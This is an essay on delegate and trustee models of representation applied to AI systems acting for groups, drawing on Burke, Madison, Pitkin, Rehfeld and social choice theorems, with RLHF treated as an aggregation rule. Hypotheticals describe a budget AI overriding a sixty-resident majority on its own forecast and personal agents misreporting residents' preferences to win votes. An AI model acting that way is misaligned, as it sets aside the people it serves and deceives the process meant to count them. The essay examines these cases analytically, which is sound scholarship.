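# Delegate versus trustee models for AI systems acting for a collective

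## Delegates, trustees and AI systems that act for many people

In political theory, a delegate is a representative who acts on the expressed preferences or instructions of the people represented, while a trustee acts on their own judgment of what is good for those people. The terms come from an old argument about whether legislators should vote as their constituents ask or as they themselves think best. Builders and users of artificial intelligence now face a version of this argument. A company that trains one chatbot for millions of people must decide whose wishes the chatbot follows when those people disagree. A public body that hands a decision to an AI system must choose whether the system should do what the public asks or what the system predicts will serve the public best.

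An invented town of 100 residents has put an AI system in charge of its yearly budget. Each year the town pays into a fund for repairing its waterworks. Sixty residents want the AI to stop the payments and return the money as a tax cut, while forty want the payments to continue. The AI has the inspection records and expects the waterworks to fail within a few years if the payments stop, costing every household much more than the tax cut would save. As a delegate following the majority, the AI would make the cut, but as a trustee it would keep up the payments. Because the AI expects the cut to hurt the people who want it, even someone who cared only about those sixty would have to choose between following their wishes and protecting their interests.

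Here, a preference is what a person says or shows they want, and an interest is what would in fact be good for them. The sixty prefer the cut, but it is against their interest if the forecast is right. There are several possible reasons for the difference. They may never have seen the inspection records and would change their minds on reading them, or they may have read the records and distrust the forecast. They may also believe the forecast and still want the money, because they are in debt this winter or plan to move away before the pipes fail. A trustee that overrides people who lack a fact is acting on something they would probably accept once they knew it. But if they know the facts and weigh them differently, the trustee is replacing their values with its own, and it is much less clear that it knows their interest better than they do.

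A delegate for 100 people also needs an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning many people's preferences into one decision or ranking. If 60 people want the money returned as a tax cut and 40 want it spent on the waterworks, majority rule returns all of it. A rule that divides the money in proportion to the votes returns 60 per cent and spends 40 per cent on the waterworks. An AI using either rule would count as a delegate, since it adds no opinion of its own about the waterworks, but the choice of rule would change the town's budget.

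### Burke's defence of independent judgment

The best-known defence of the trustee model is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given on 3 November 1774. Bristol had just elected Burke as one of its two members of Parliament. The other had apparently told the voters that their instructions ought to bind him, and Burke felt obliged to explain why he would not make the same promise.

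Burke conceded that a representative should live in close contact with his constituents, give their wishes great weight and always put their interest before his own. But he thought a representative should not give up his judgment, and he told the voters that a representative "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion."

Burke took legislation to be a matter of reason and judgment, though he granted that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will ought to prevail over his. He objected that binding instructions fix the conclusion before anyone has heard the debate, and leave the decision to people who are perhaps three hundred miles from those deliberating. He also argued that Parliament is the assembly of one nation with one interest, so a member should do nothing to advance a local wish that would plainly damage the rest of the country.

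The argument from deliberation only partly applies to the town. Burke's voters were too far away to hear the debate or reply to it in time. An AI could show all 100 residents the inspection records in an afternoon and ask them again. If the sixty still wanted the cut, distance would no longer explain the disagreement. Burke's concession that voters have priority on matters of inclination would then start to count against the trustee, because how a household weighs money now against water later looks more like inclination than an error of reasoning.

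The cut hurts the sixty as well as the forty, so his appeal to the good of the whole nation does not settle the example as it stands. It would settle it if the sixty had their own wells and only the forty depended on the waterworks. The trustee would then be protecting one group from another, which requires a different justification from protecting people against their own choices.

### Madison and the right to instruct

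The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* presents James Madison, one of the main framers of the US Constitution, as the thinker most strongly associated with the delegate position. The entry relies on his phrase "the delegation of the Government" to a small number of elected citizens. Madison's own texts make this classification hard to accept.

In *The Federalist 10*, a newspaper essay of November 1787, Madison praised representatives for improving on what the people want. He wrote that passing public opinion through an elected body can "refine and enlarge the public views", and that the result may be closer to the public good than a vote of the people themselves. He worried about majorities in particular. A majority that sets taxes is judge in its own cause, because it saves every shilling it shifts onto the minority.

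Madison also saw that the opposite effect was possible, since men with "sinister designs" might win the votes and then betray the voters. He proposed a large republic as the remedy and did not mention instructions. A large electorate has more good candidates to choose from and is harder to win by trickery, and it contains so many different interests that a majority will seldom share a motive to oppress anyone. Little of this helps the town, because one hundred people choosing a budget system from a handful of suppliers have few candidates and no great variety of interests.

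A few months later, Madison, in *Federalist, no. 63*, defended a senate as a protection for the people against "their own temporary errors and delusions". He argued that people sometimes call for measures they will later be the first to regret, and that a steady body of citizens should then hold those measures back until reason returns. But he also held that the "cool and deliberate sense of the community" ought to win in the end, so his senate is a trustee with a time limit. In the town, an AI following this model would keep paying into the fund this year, publish its forecast, put the question again next year, and make the cut if the sixty had not changed their minds. The arrangement suits people who are angry or misinformed. It does less for the household in debt this winter, because a year's delay amounts to a refusal for them.

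The clearest evidence of Madison's view comes from a debate in the US House of Representatives on 15 August 1789, over the text that became the First Amendment. Tucker moved to add a right of the people "to instruct their Representatives". Madison answered that the people could already speak, publish and petition, and that if the new words meant representatives had to obey, then "the declaration is not true." He described a representative who is instructed to support a measure but knows of circumstances, unknown to his constituents, that convince him it will endanger the public good. Apart from the waterworks, this is the same situation as in the town example. Madison thought the representative did not have to sacrifice his judgment to that of his constituents.

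Page and Gerry argued the other side at length. Page said that the people's right to consult about the common good was worth little if they could not then instruct their representatives, and that laws that failed to satisfy the public would lose its support anyway. Gerry argued that the framers had built checks into the Constitution because they expected government to go wrong, and that members should not suppose themselves more perfect than other people. Instructions would add another check and bring in knowledge from people outside public life who saw things that the House did not. Gerry thought the proposed wording would still let a representative disobey instructions, at the risk of losing the next election, but he also believed that the people had a right to make their instructions binding.

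Gerry's reasoning applies to AI better than most of his opponents' arguments that day. The town's AI may have the inspection records and still be wrong about the pipes, or lack information that every resident has. An instruction from sixty people is evidence, and a system that discards it needs good reason to treat its own information as better.

The opponents' strongest arguments were about what instructions would do to an assembly. Sherman said members would have nothing left to do except lay their instructions on the table. Smith of South Carolina argued that a single member could then cast all of a state's votes, at less expense. He meant this as a reason to reject the motion, but it is a workable design for software, since one program could collect the instructions and count them. Such a program would still face a problem Hartley raised, that instructions might vary so much that no majority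 of members had orders to agree on any one point. The amendment never included the proposed words.

### The imperative mandate

The strict form of delegation is the imperative mandate, under which constituents give a representative binding instructions and can usually recall (remove) one who departs from them. It is older than the debate between Burke and his colleague. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, traced its history in *Rapport sur le mandat impératif et les pratiques similaires* (2009). In medieval León and Castile, towns gave their deputies to the Cortes, the parliament, precise instructions on each agenda item and as a rule made them swear before a public officer to follow them. In the fifteenth century, the monarchs began to state in the summons what kind of mandate they wanted deputies to bring. The towns objected, and lost control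 of their representatives. Whoever drafts the terms of a mandate holds much of the power in it, and this also applies when a company writes the terms on which an AI system takes instructions.

The modern version owes most to Marx's *The Civil War in France*, written in 1871 about the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that had just held the city for two months. Marx described a plan for all of France that the Commune had no time to carry out. Local assemblies would send delegates to higher bodies, each removable at any time and bound by formal instructions. He defended the plan by comparing voters with an employer, who generally knows how to put the right man in the right place and corrects a mistake promptly. The comparison supports quick dismissal but not binding instructions, because an employer hires a manager partly to avoid making every decision, and so allows him a fair amount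 of discretion. A few paragraphs later Marx even called the working men of the towns "the natural trustees" of the rural producers' interests.

Communist states adopted the imperative mandate and wrote recall into their constitutions. In Soviet-type systems the party administered the mandate instead of the voters, and the Venice Commission found that recall went unused there except in Hungary in 1989. The Hungarian attempts failed, although 18 deputies gave up their seats. A formal right of recall evidently does little for voters if another body controls the procedure.

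Most European democracies reject the imperative mandate, and the constitutions of France, Germany, Italy and Spain all prohibit it for members of parliament. The Venice Commission's *Report on the Recall of Mayors and Local Elected Representatives* (2019) explains that members of a deliberative assembly should reach their decisions after consultation and debate, which instructions would pre-empt. The prohibition does not cover executive officeholders such as mayors. Germany's Bundesrat also works differently from a chamber of independent representatives. Its members speak for the governments of the federal states, which can recall them, and each state casts its votes as a block.

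A budget-setting AI fits neither category well. It makes a decision that an assembly would normally make, but it has no colleagues whose arguments might change the outcome. The European reason for freeing representatives from instructions therefore mostly does not apply. Anyone who wants the AI to act as a trustee needs another reason, such as better forecasts or the protection of the forty.

In practice, too, voters can have the power to recall a representative without the power to instruct one. Since 2015, British voters have been able to seek the recall of a member of Parliament, but only after a prison sentence, a sufficiently long suspension from the House or a conviction for false expenses claims. The Venice Commission lists these conditions, and disobeying the voters is not among them, so members remain free to vote on policy as they see fit.

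### Pitkin on why both sides are right

Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* provided the framework for most later work on the subject. She defines representing, at its most basic, as making present again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the four views of representation she distinguished. The formalistic view concerns the institutions of authorisation, by which a representative gets the right to act for others, and accountability, by which it must answer to them afterwards. On the descriptive view, a representative resembles the people it represents. On the symbolic view, it stands for them in their eyes, so the test is whether they accept it. The substantive view concerns what the representative does on their behalf, and includes the debate between the delegate and trustee models.

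An AI system can be representative on one view and not on another. Suppose a firm fits a model to survey answers from all 100 residents of a town, so that the model's opinions closely match theirs. The model is a good descriptive representative. But if no resident ever agreed to let it set the budget, it has no authorisation to do so, however closely it resembles them.

Pitkin concluded that "both sides are right" in the dispute between the delegate and trustee models, because representation makes two demands. The represented must be present in what the representative does, or else it is merely ruling them. They must also be absent in some sense, or they would not need a representative, so the representative must itself act. Her own standard combines these demands by requiring a representative to promote the interest of the represented in a way that responds to their wishes and that they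 do not object to. The representative need not always follow those wishes, but it must not conflict with them seriously and persistently.

This standard works reasonably well as a test of a relationship over several years. An AI would meet it if it kept up the waterworks payments once, explained why, and most of the sixty residents came to agree. It would fail if it overruled them every year while they protested, however good its forecasts. The standard helps much less in the first year, when the sixty object, the AI has its forecast, and the budget is due. Pitkin accepted this limit. A representative in that position fails either as a delegate or as a trustee, and she preferred to keep the paradox rather than define it away.

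### Rehfeld's three distinctions

In 2009 the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld argued that the paradox arises partly because the terms "delegate" and "trustee" each combine answers to three separate questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his analysis.

One question is whether the representative seeks the good of the whole group or only part of it. Burke contrasts a member of Parliament, who serves the nation, with an ambassador, who serves one interest. In the town, an AI might aim at the welfare of all 100 residents, of the sixty, or of a single person.

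Representatives also differ in their source of judgment. A representative may work out for itself what the chosen good requires, or it may rely on someone else's view. Under Rehfeld's wording, that someone can be any third party. It is usually the constituents, but it could also be a political party, a church or, for an AI system, the company that built it.

The remaining distinction is responsiveness, the degree to which the prospect of sanctions shapes what the representative does. For a politician, the usual sanction is losing the next election. Voters can also rely less on sanctions and choose someone who already wants what they want. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge has developed this alternative in her work on accountability.

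The textbook trustee seeks the good of all, relies on its own judgment and pays little attention to sanctions, while the textbook delegate seeks the good of its constituents, follows their judgment and fears dismissal. These answers can be combined differently. A member of parliament could care only about Bristol and still decide alone what Bristol needs, and a nation could instruct its lawmakers to serve the nation as a whole. Responsiveness to sanctions is a matter of degree, but if it is divided into weak and strong, the three questions yield eight types. The last column of the table gives an illustrative human case of each.

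| Whose good | Whose judgment | Response to sanctions | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Its own | Weak | Burke's member of Parliament |
| Everyone's | Its own | Strong | Madison's elected lawmaker |
| Everyone's | Another's | Weak | A tenured official who applies a policy that others wrote |
| Everyone's | Another's | Strong | A lawmaker whom the whole people instruct and can remove |
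| A part's | Its own | Weak | A volunteer who campaigns for a group as she thinks best |
| A part's | Its own | Strong | A lobbyist whose clients judge by results |
| A part's | Another's | Weak | An envoy who follows instructions out of loyalty |
| A part's | Another's | Strong | Marx's delegate under an imperative mandate |

The table helps clear up the confusion over how to classify Madison. He and Burke agreed that a representative should seek the general good using his own judgment. They differed mainly over sanctions. Burke called his judgment a trust from Providence, and held himself answerable for its abuse. On the Venice Commission's reading, Madison left representatives free between elections and relied on the voters' power to remove them afterwards. Readers who treat responsiveness as the whole distinction will therefore class Madison as a delegate, while those who focus on judgment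 will group him with Burke.

The eight types do not specify who has the authority to choose among them. Constituents can instruct a representative to act as a trustee. Suppose the town votes, 90 to 10, for a charter that tells the AI to protect the waterworks as it judges best. The next winter, sixty residents ask for the tax cut and the AI refuses. It is relying on its own judgment, as the town told it to do. Anyone who objects that the AI has ignored the voters would have to explain why the request from sixty residents should override the earlier vote of ninety.

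Madison's reply to Gerry in the House of Representatives suggests one solution. He said that the people can change their constitution whenever they please, but must conform to it while it stands. On that principle, the sixty may have their tax cut if they first amend the charter through its own procedure. Burke could not have claimed this kind of authority from the speech alone, because he announced his terms after winning the election, and so nobody in Bristol had voted for him because of them.

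### Two ways for an AI to act for a population

AI systems can act for many people in two main arrangements. A shared model is a single AI system that behaves the same way for everyone in a population and affects them all. Examples are the budget-setting AI and a chatbot whose developer gives it the same rules for all users. A personal agent is an AI system that speaks or votes for one person in a group decision. If the town used personal agents, it would have 100 of them, and an aggregation rule would combine their votes into a budget.

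When each resident has a personal agent, the agents' votes are combined in the open, and a resident can check how her own agent voted. A shared model combines residents' preferences internally or during training, where residents may not see it happen and the developer may never have deliberately chosen a rule for doing it.

A common way of shaping a shared model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of the model's outputs and mark which one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons to predict which outputs people will favour, and then adjust the original model towards outputs that score well. Because the procedure combines many people's comparisons into one score, it works as an aggregation rule even if its designers didn't intend it to, and which rule it is depends on the mathematics. The people who make the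 comparisons are often not the people whom the finished system will affect.

Rehfeld's distinctions help classify particular designs. A shared model that forecasts the welfare of all 100 residents of a town, sets the budget accordingly, and keeps the job for five years whatever happens would match Burke's position. If the residents could vote each year on whether to replace it, and it were trained to take that vote into account, it would match Madison's position, although its forecasts and its concern for the whole town would stay the same.

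A politician changes course for fear of sanctions such as losing a seat, but residents can retrain an AI system or switch it off whether or not that prospect affects its behaviour. A system can therefore be entirely removable and still be unresponsive in Rehfeld's sense. A responsive system would adjust before making an unpopular budget, whereas the town's residents could act against a merely removable one only after it had made the budget.

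A shared model that applies fixed rules from its developer belongs in a different category, with the tenured official. Suppose one rule forbids running down any repair fund. The model aims at everyone's good, but it relies on the developer's judgment, which the residents cannot change. The sixty would find it hard to tell the model from a trustee, since both refuse the tax cut. But the usual argument for a trustee does not apply to the model, because the developer wrote the rule without having heard of the town. Burke defended a representative who had heard the arguments, and Madison defended one who knew of circumstances that his constituents did not.

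The fourth design gives each resident a personal agent that votes exactly as instructed and that the resident can replace at any time. This is the imperative mandate with a constituency of one. Each agent follows one person's wishes, so it needs no rule for combining preferences. That difficulty arises at the vote count instead, where 100 such agents would produce the same 60 to 40 result as the residents themselves.

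Personal agents need not be delegates, and the result can change if even a minority of them are not. If eleven of the sixty agents voted for what they judged good for their residents, and shared the forecast about the waterworks, the tax cut would lose by 49 to 51. If all 100 did so, the payments would continue by 100 votes to none, even though most residents wanted them to stop. If all 100 agents also ran on the same model, their unanimous vote would carry little more information than a single forecast, because an error in the model's forecast about the pipes would affect every vote.

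## Why counting votes does not settle what a delegate should do

A delegate for a whole population needs some rule for combining people's preferences. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, when there are only two options, majority rule is the only method that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out. The method must give a result for any combination of votes, treat all voters alike and treat both options alike. And when voters switch to an option, the switch must never hurt that option and must break any tie in its favour. If the town could only return all the money or pay all of it into the waterworks fund, a delegate that followed the sixty would be using a method that is hard to improve on, but this no longer holds when there is a third option.

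### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose the town could also spend the money on the school roof, and consider just three residents.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Tax cut | Waterworks | School |
| Ben | Waterworks | School | Tax cut |
| Carla | School | Tax cut | Waterworks |

Ana and Carla prefer the tax cut to the waterworks, Ana and Ben prefer the waterworks to the school, and Ben and Carla prefer the school to the tax cut. Each resident has a consistent ranking, but every option loses to another by two votes to one. There is therefore no majority winner, meaning an option that beats every other in head-to-head votes. Such an option is also called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who published this paradox in 1785.

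An AI could still reach a decision by holding two votes in a row, with the winner of the first put against the remaining option. If the first vote is between the tax cut and the waterworks, the tax cut wins and then loses to the school. If it is between the waterworks and the school, the waterworks wins and then loses to the tax cut. If it is between the school and the tax cut, the school wins and then loses to the waterworks. The option left for the second vote always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the budget and can then point to a majority vote in its favour.

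Cycles need not be common. Three residents can rank three options in 216 ways, and only 12 produce a cycle. If all rankings are equally likely, the share rises with the number of voters and options, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. Real voters' rankings tend not to be equally likely, because their opinions have common causes.

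Reasonable voting rules can also disagree when there is no cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Under plurality rule, where the candidate with the most first places wins, A wins with eight first places, even though 13 of the 21 voters put A last. C is the majority winner because it beats every rival head to head, defeating A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. But B has the highest Borda score, which measures how often voters prefer an option to a randomly chosen alternative. B wins 44 of its 63 comparisons (21 voters times three rivals), while C wins 38, A 24 and D 20.

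A delegate told to elect whomever the voters want could therefore defend choosing A, B or C from the same ballots. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in which three well-known methods each put a different option first. In RLHF, standard reward learning behaves like the Borda rule, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

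### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could do better. He considered every possible rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking, and set five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states them in their modern form:

- **Unrestricted domain:** The rule works whatever rankings people happen to hold.
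- **Social ordering:** The result is a consistent ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** The collective ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** There is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

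Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five. Head-to-head majority voting fails only on social ordering.

The standard proof uses the cycle from the table of Ana, Ben and Carla. A group is decisive if the collective ranking always follows its members when they agree. By weak Pareto, the whole town is decisive. The conditions also imply that a group which gets its way on one pair of options, against everyone outside the group, will get its way on every pair. Suppose a decisive group is split into two parts. One part ranks the options as Ana does, the other as Ben does, and everyone outside the group ranks them as Carla does. The whole group prefers the waterworks to the school, so the collective ranking does too. If it also puts the tax cut above the school, Ana's part has got its way alone, because everybody else prefers the school to the tax cut. If it does not,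 the school is at least level with the tax cut, so the waterworks ranks above the tax cut, which only Ben's part wanted. Either way, one part is decisive without the other. Repeating the split eventually leaves a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

Most voting rules in practical use avoid this problem by giving up independence. The town example shows this if we add a third option that nobody likes, a new town hall. The sixty rank the tax cut first, the waterworks second and the town hall last. The forty rank the waterworks first, the tax cut second and the town hall last. Under the Borda rule, with two points for a first place and one for a second, the tax cut wins by 160 points to 140. If the forty now move the town hall above the tax cut, the tax cut falls to 120 points and the waterworks wins with 140. The town's choice between the tax cut and the waterworks has changed even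 though nobody changed how they rank those two.

Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson that a rule for combining rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators, small ruling groups and individual vetoes. A delegate can still have a workable rule for collective choice, but somebody must decide which of Arrow's conditions the rule gives up.

### Voting strategically

The forty might insincerely move the town hall up their rankings to get a better result. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this temptation is almost unavoidable. If a rule accepts all possible rankings, always names a single winner and can elect any of at least three options, then some voter will sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking, unless the rule makes one person a dictator.

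A single voter can change the result of a vote by misreporting her preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Arrow, two voters rank four candidates B, A, C, D, and a third ranks them A, B, C, D. Candidates get four points for each first place, three for each second, two for each third and one for each last, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the third voter moves B to the bottom of her ballot, B drops to 9 points and A wins.

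Defenders of voting reply that people rarely know enough about other ballots to vote strategically, and that under some voting rules it is extremely hard to calculate how. Both replies are weaker when personal agents cast the votes, because the agents could forecast one another's ballots and would have plenty of computing power. An agent told to get its resident the best available outcome would sometimes have to lie about what the resident wants. Suppose all 100 agents did so in the town's Borda vote, each ranking the rival of its resident's favourite last. The totals would then badly misrepresent public opinion. The tax cut would win with 120 points, but the town hall, which every resident likes least, would come second with 100, ahead of the waterworks with 80.

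### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen found a conflict between following unanimous preferences and leaving people in charge of their private lives. His example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for Lewd to read it.

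It seems right that each man should decide what he reads. Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it, so "Lewd reads" should rank above "nobody reads". Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so "nobody reads" should rank above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so a rule that respects unanimity must rank them in that order, and the three rankings then form a cycle.

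Sen proved that no rule can handle all possible preferences, avoid cycles, follow every unanimous preference, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each. In his example, if two men, Lewd and Prude, each decide for themselves whether to read a book, Lewd reads it and Prude does not, although both would have preferred the reverse.

Many readers will feel that unanimity should not decide the outcome here, because each man's ranking depends on a wish to control the other's reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice reports a similar response, requiring that preferences be tolerant. Other critics argue that Sen's condition misdescribes what a right is. The entry points out that Sen had in mind a planner ranking whole states of society, not a method of voting. His paradox therefore applies to a trustee at least as much as to a delegate.

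### Deciding issue by issue

An AI that acts for a population will make many decisions, and the simplest delegate would put each one to a separate majority vote. Anscombe's paradox, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, shows how this can go wrong. Five voters consider three proposals.

| Voter | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 2 of 3 |
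| 2 | No | Yes | No | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Result | Passes 3 to 2 | Passes 3 to 2 | Passes 3 to 2 | |

All three proposals pass, but voters 1, 2 and 3, a majority of the five, each lose on two of them. If the AI instead held a single vote on whether to pass all three proposals or none, and the voters cared equally about each proposal, those same three voters would defeat the package 3 to 2. A delegate could therefore honestly report a majority for either outcome, depending on how it held the vote.

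Arithmetic limits how often this can happen. If most voters lose on most issues, then more than half of the voters cast more than half of their votes for the losing side, so more than a quarter of all votes are losing votes. The paradox is therefore impossible whenever the winning side averages at least three quarters of the vote. It is a risk when an AI decides a long series of close questions. In that case, the AI should check how each person has fared across the whole series.

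Counting votes is also difficult when the issues are logically connected. Suppose all 100 residents agree that the waterworks payments should continue if and only if both the pipes will fail soon without them and the town could not afford the emergency repairs, but they disagree about whether these conditions hold.

| Residents | Will the pipes fail? | Would repairs be unaffordable? | Should payments continue? |
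|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | No | Yes | No |
| 30 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 70 to 30 | Yes, 70 to 30 | No, 60 to 40 |

Every resident reasons correctly, but a majority accepts each premise and a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The philosopher Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma, generalising a problem that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had described in courts with several judges. In 2002 Christian List and Pettit proved that replacing majority voting would not remove the difficulty, because no rule can accept every consistent set of individual opinions, always return a complete and consistent set of collective opinions, treat everyone equally, and settle each proposition in the same way from people's opinions on that proposition alone.

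An AI that counted the residents' conclusions would make the tax cut. If it counted their premises and drew the inference itself, it would continue the payments and look like a trustee, since it would be refusing what sixty residents asked for. But all its factual beliefs would have come from the residents. A critic who looked only at the decision and the vote could not tell whether the AI had substituted its judgment for the residents'.

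Counting votes on premises also has a drawback, because someone must decide which questions are the premises. Chatbot developers face the same choice between counting premises and counting conclusions. Asking people what principles a chatbot should follow is like counting premises, and asking them to rate its answers is more like counting conclusions. The two methods could produce different chatbots even if the same people answered sincerely both times.

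### Mishra on training with human feedback

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied the theorems of Arrow and Sen to RLHF. He treated the people who compare a model's outputs as voters and the outputs as options. He concluded from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule would let developers train a model while treating all these people equally. He concluded from Sen's theorem that a model trained democratically cannot respect the private ethical preferences of more than one person. He recommended that developers publish their voting rules and build models for particular groups of users instead of one model aligned with everybody.

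Arrow's theorem supports less than the first conclusion suggests. It leaves many rules that treat people equally, though each breaks at least one of the other conditions. RLHF gives every output a score, and scores always produce a consistent ranking. But RLHF behaves like the Borda rule, so it breaks the independence condition, which is a weakness but does not make the training undemocratic.

Mishra's example of rules that disagree also contains a mistake. In the example, 30 per cent of people rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, while 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1 and 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. He writes that plurality selects output 1 and majority rule selects output 2. But plurality selects output 2, which has the most first places. Output 1 would win a runoff against output 2 by 55 to 45 after output 3 was eliminated. There is no majority winner, because the head-to-head votes produce a cycle.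 The example still shows that the choice of rule matters, and Mishra could equally well have used it to show why majority rule can fail.

The example for Sen's theorem has a more serious problem, which is that it contains no contradiction. Its three outputs call a political party fascist (output 1), deny that it is fascist (output 2), or describe its agenda as complicated (output 3). Person A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and person B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences puts output 3 above output 1 and output 2 above output 3, and that this conflicts with unanimity. But A and B agree only that output 3 is better than output 1, and the ranking 2, 3, 1 is consistent with that. To recreate Sen's cycle, B would have to rank the outputs 1, 2, 3, which would be strange for someone who thinks the party is not fascist.

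The case also probably does not involve private preferences in Sen's sense, because what a shared model tells everyone about a party is a public matter, unlike what Prude reads. Mishra later gives a better example, a student who does not want a classroom chatbot to show them language they find racist. A personal setting could give each student that choice. Sen's theorem would then matter only if students also had strong preferences about what other students' chatbots said. In that case, the developer could protect each student's setting even when everybody would prefer some exchange.

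Mishra goes further, writing that any AI agent built with RLHF will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension." Sen proved only that no rule works for every possible combination of preferences, not that every actual combination causes a conflict, let alone that each person loses something in every case. If all the users agreed, a model could satisfy them all.

The recommendation to publish the voting rule still holds despite these objections, because different rules can produce different models from the same feedback. The case for narrower models needs a different argument, because Arrow's theorem applies to a group of three people as much as to three million. Dividing users into groups helps only if the people within each group want more similar things than users as a whole do.

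### Learning from actions that have consequences

If people can gain by misreporting what they want, an AI might learn more from what they do. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a robot helps a person whose goals it must infer. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) extended the model to a robot that serves many people with different goals. In the version they analyse most closely, each person demonstrates a course of action, and the robot infers what everyone values and tries to maximise the sum of their rewards.

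Demonstrations can be dishonest too. Suppose a robot copies the average of two residents' demonstrations. One wants 40 per cent of the budget to go to the waterworks, and the other wants 80 per cent. If both demonstrate honestly, the robot spends 60 per cent. If the resident who wants 40 per cent demonstrates zero instead, the average falls to 40. Fickinger and colleagues showed that for a common family of learning algorithms, a computer can find the best dishonest demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation does not prevent this kind of manipulation.

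Adding chance to the voting rule does not remove the problem either, as Gibbard showed in 1978 when he extended his earlier result. Under his conditions, a rule that never rewards dishonesty must be a random mixture of two unattractive kinds of procedure. One kind limits the possible outcomes to two, and the other lets a single person choose from a set of lotteries.

Fickinger and colleagues avoid this result by making the demonstrations matter to the people who give them, an arrangement they call "collegial". Each person cares about the reward from their own demonstration, multiplied by a weight β, plus the reward from what the robot does later. They report that if rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, nobody gains by lying once β is greater than M. In a task with a single step, this is because a person who chooses dishonestly loses at least one unit of reward from their demonstration,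 which counts as β, and can gain at most M by influencing the robot.

The condition is hard to meet when rewards need not be whole numbers. The required weight, β, then depends on the gap between a person's best option and the next best, and it grows without limit as that gap shrinks towards zero. A lower weight still helps. Fickinger and colleagues calculated that, with three voters, three options and plurality voting, one third of possible preferences give a voter reason to act strategically when demonstrations have no consequences. The share falls to one ninth when β equals 1.

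Fickinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from conversations there. Pranksters got it to make racist remarks in less than 24 hours. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where people would have faced consequences for such remarks. That is probably too confident, but fewer people would have joined in.

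The method has a serious limitation for an AI that acts on a large scale. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) explained in an earlier paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, that Gibbard's theorem applies when people's demonstrations matter little to them compared with the robot's later actions. The demonstrations matter less the more often the robot acts. Someone who spends a few seconds comparing two chatbot answers is barely affected by the choice, while the resulting model may answer millions of people.

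Actions reflect wealth as well as preferences. The town's AI could look at which residents had bought water tanks, but the household in debt would have no tank however much it feared a failure. People also demonstrate only their favourite option, which can hide a good compromise. Fickinger and colleagues give an example in which one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it.

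### Ways out and what they cost

The theorems' conditions do not all apply to every decision. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as different amounts of money for the waterworks, and each person has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black proved that with an odd number of voters and such preferences, called single-peaked, majority voting never cycles and the median voter's favourite beats every other option. Nobody gains by lying about their favourite amount either. In the town, sixty residents want to pay nothing, so the median is zero and a delegate has a clear instruction to stop the payments.

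But an AI can use this method only where people see the options along one line. Once the school roof is an option, the residents' preferences may have no such structure, though discussion might create it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice cites experiments that compared people's preferences before and after deliberation, and the results were consistent with that idea. The preferences still have to become single-peaked without the designer imposing it, because a designer who assumes they are single-peaked will get wrong answers from everyone whose preferences are not.

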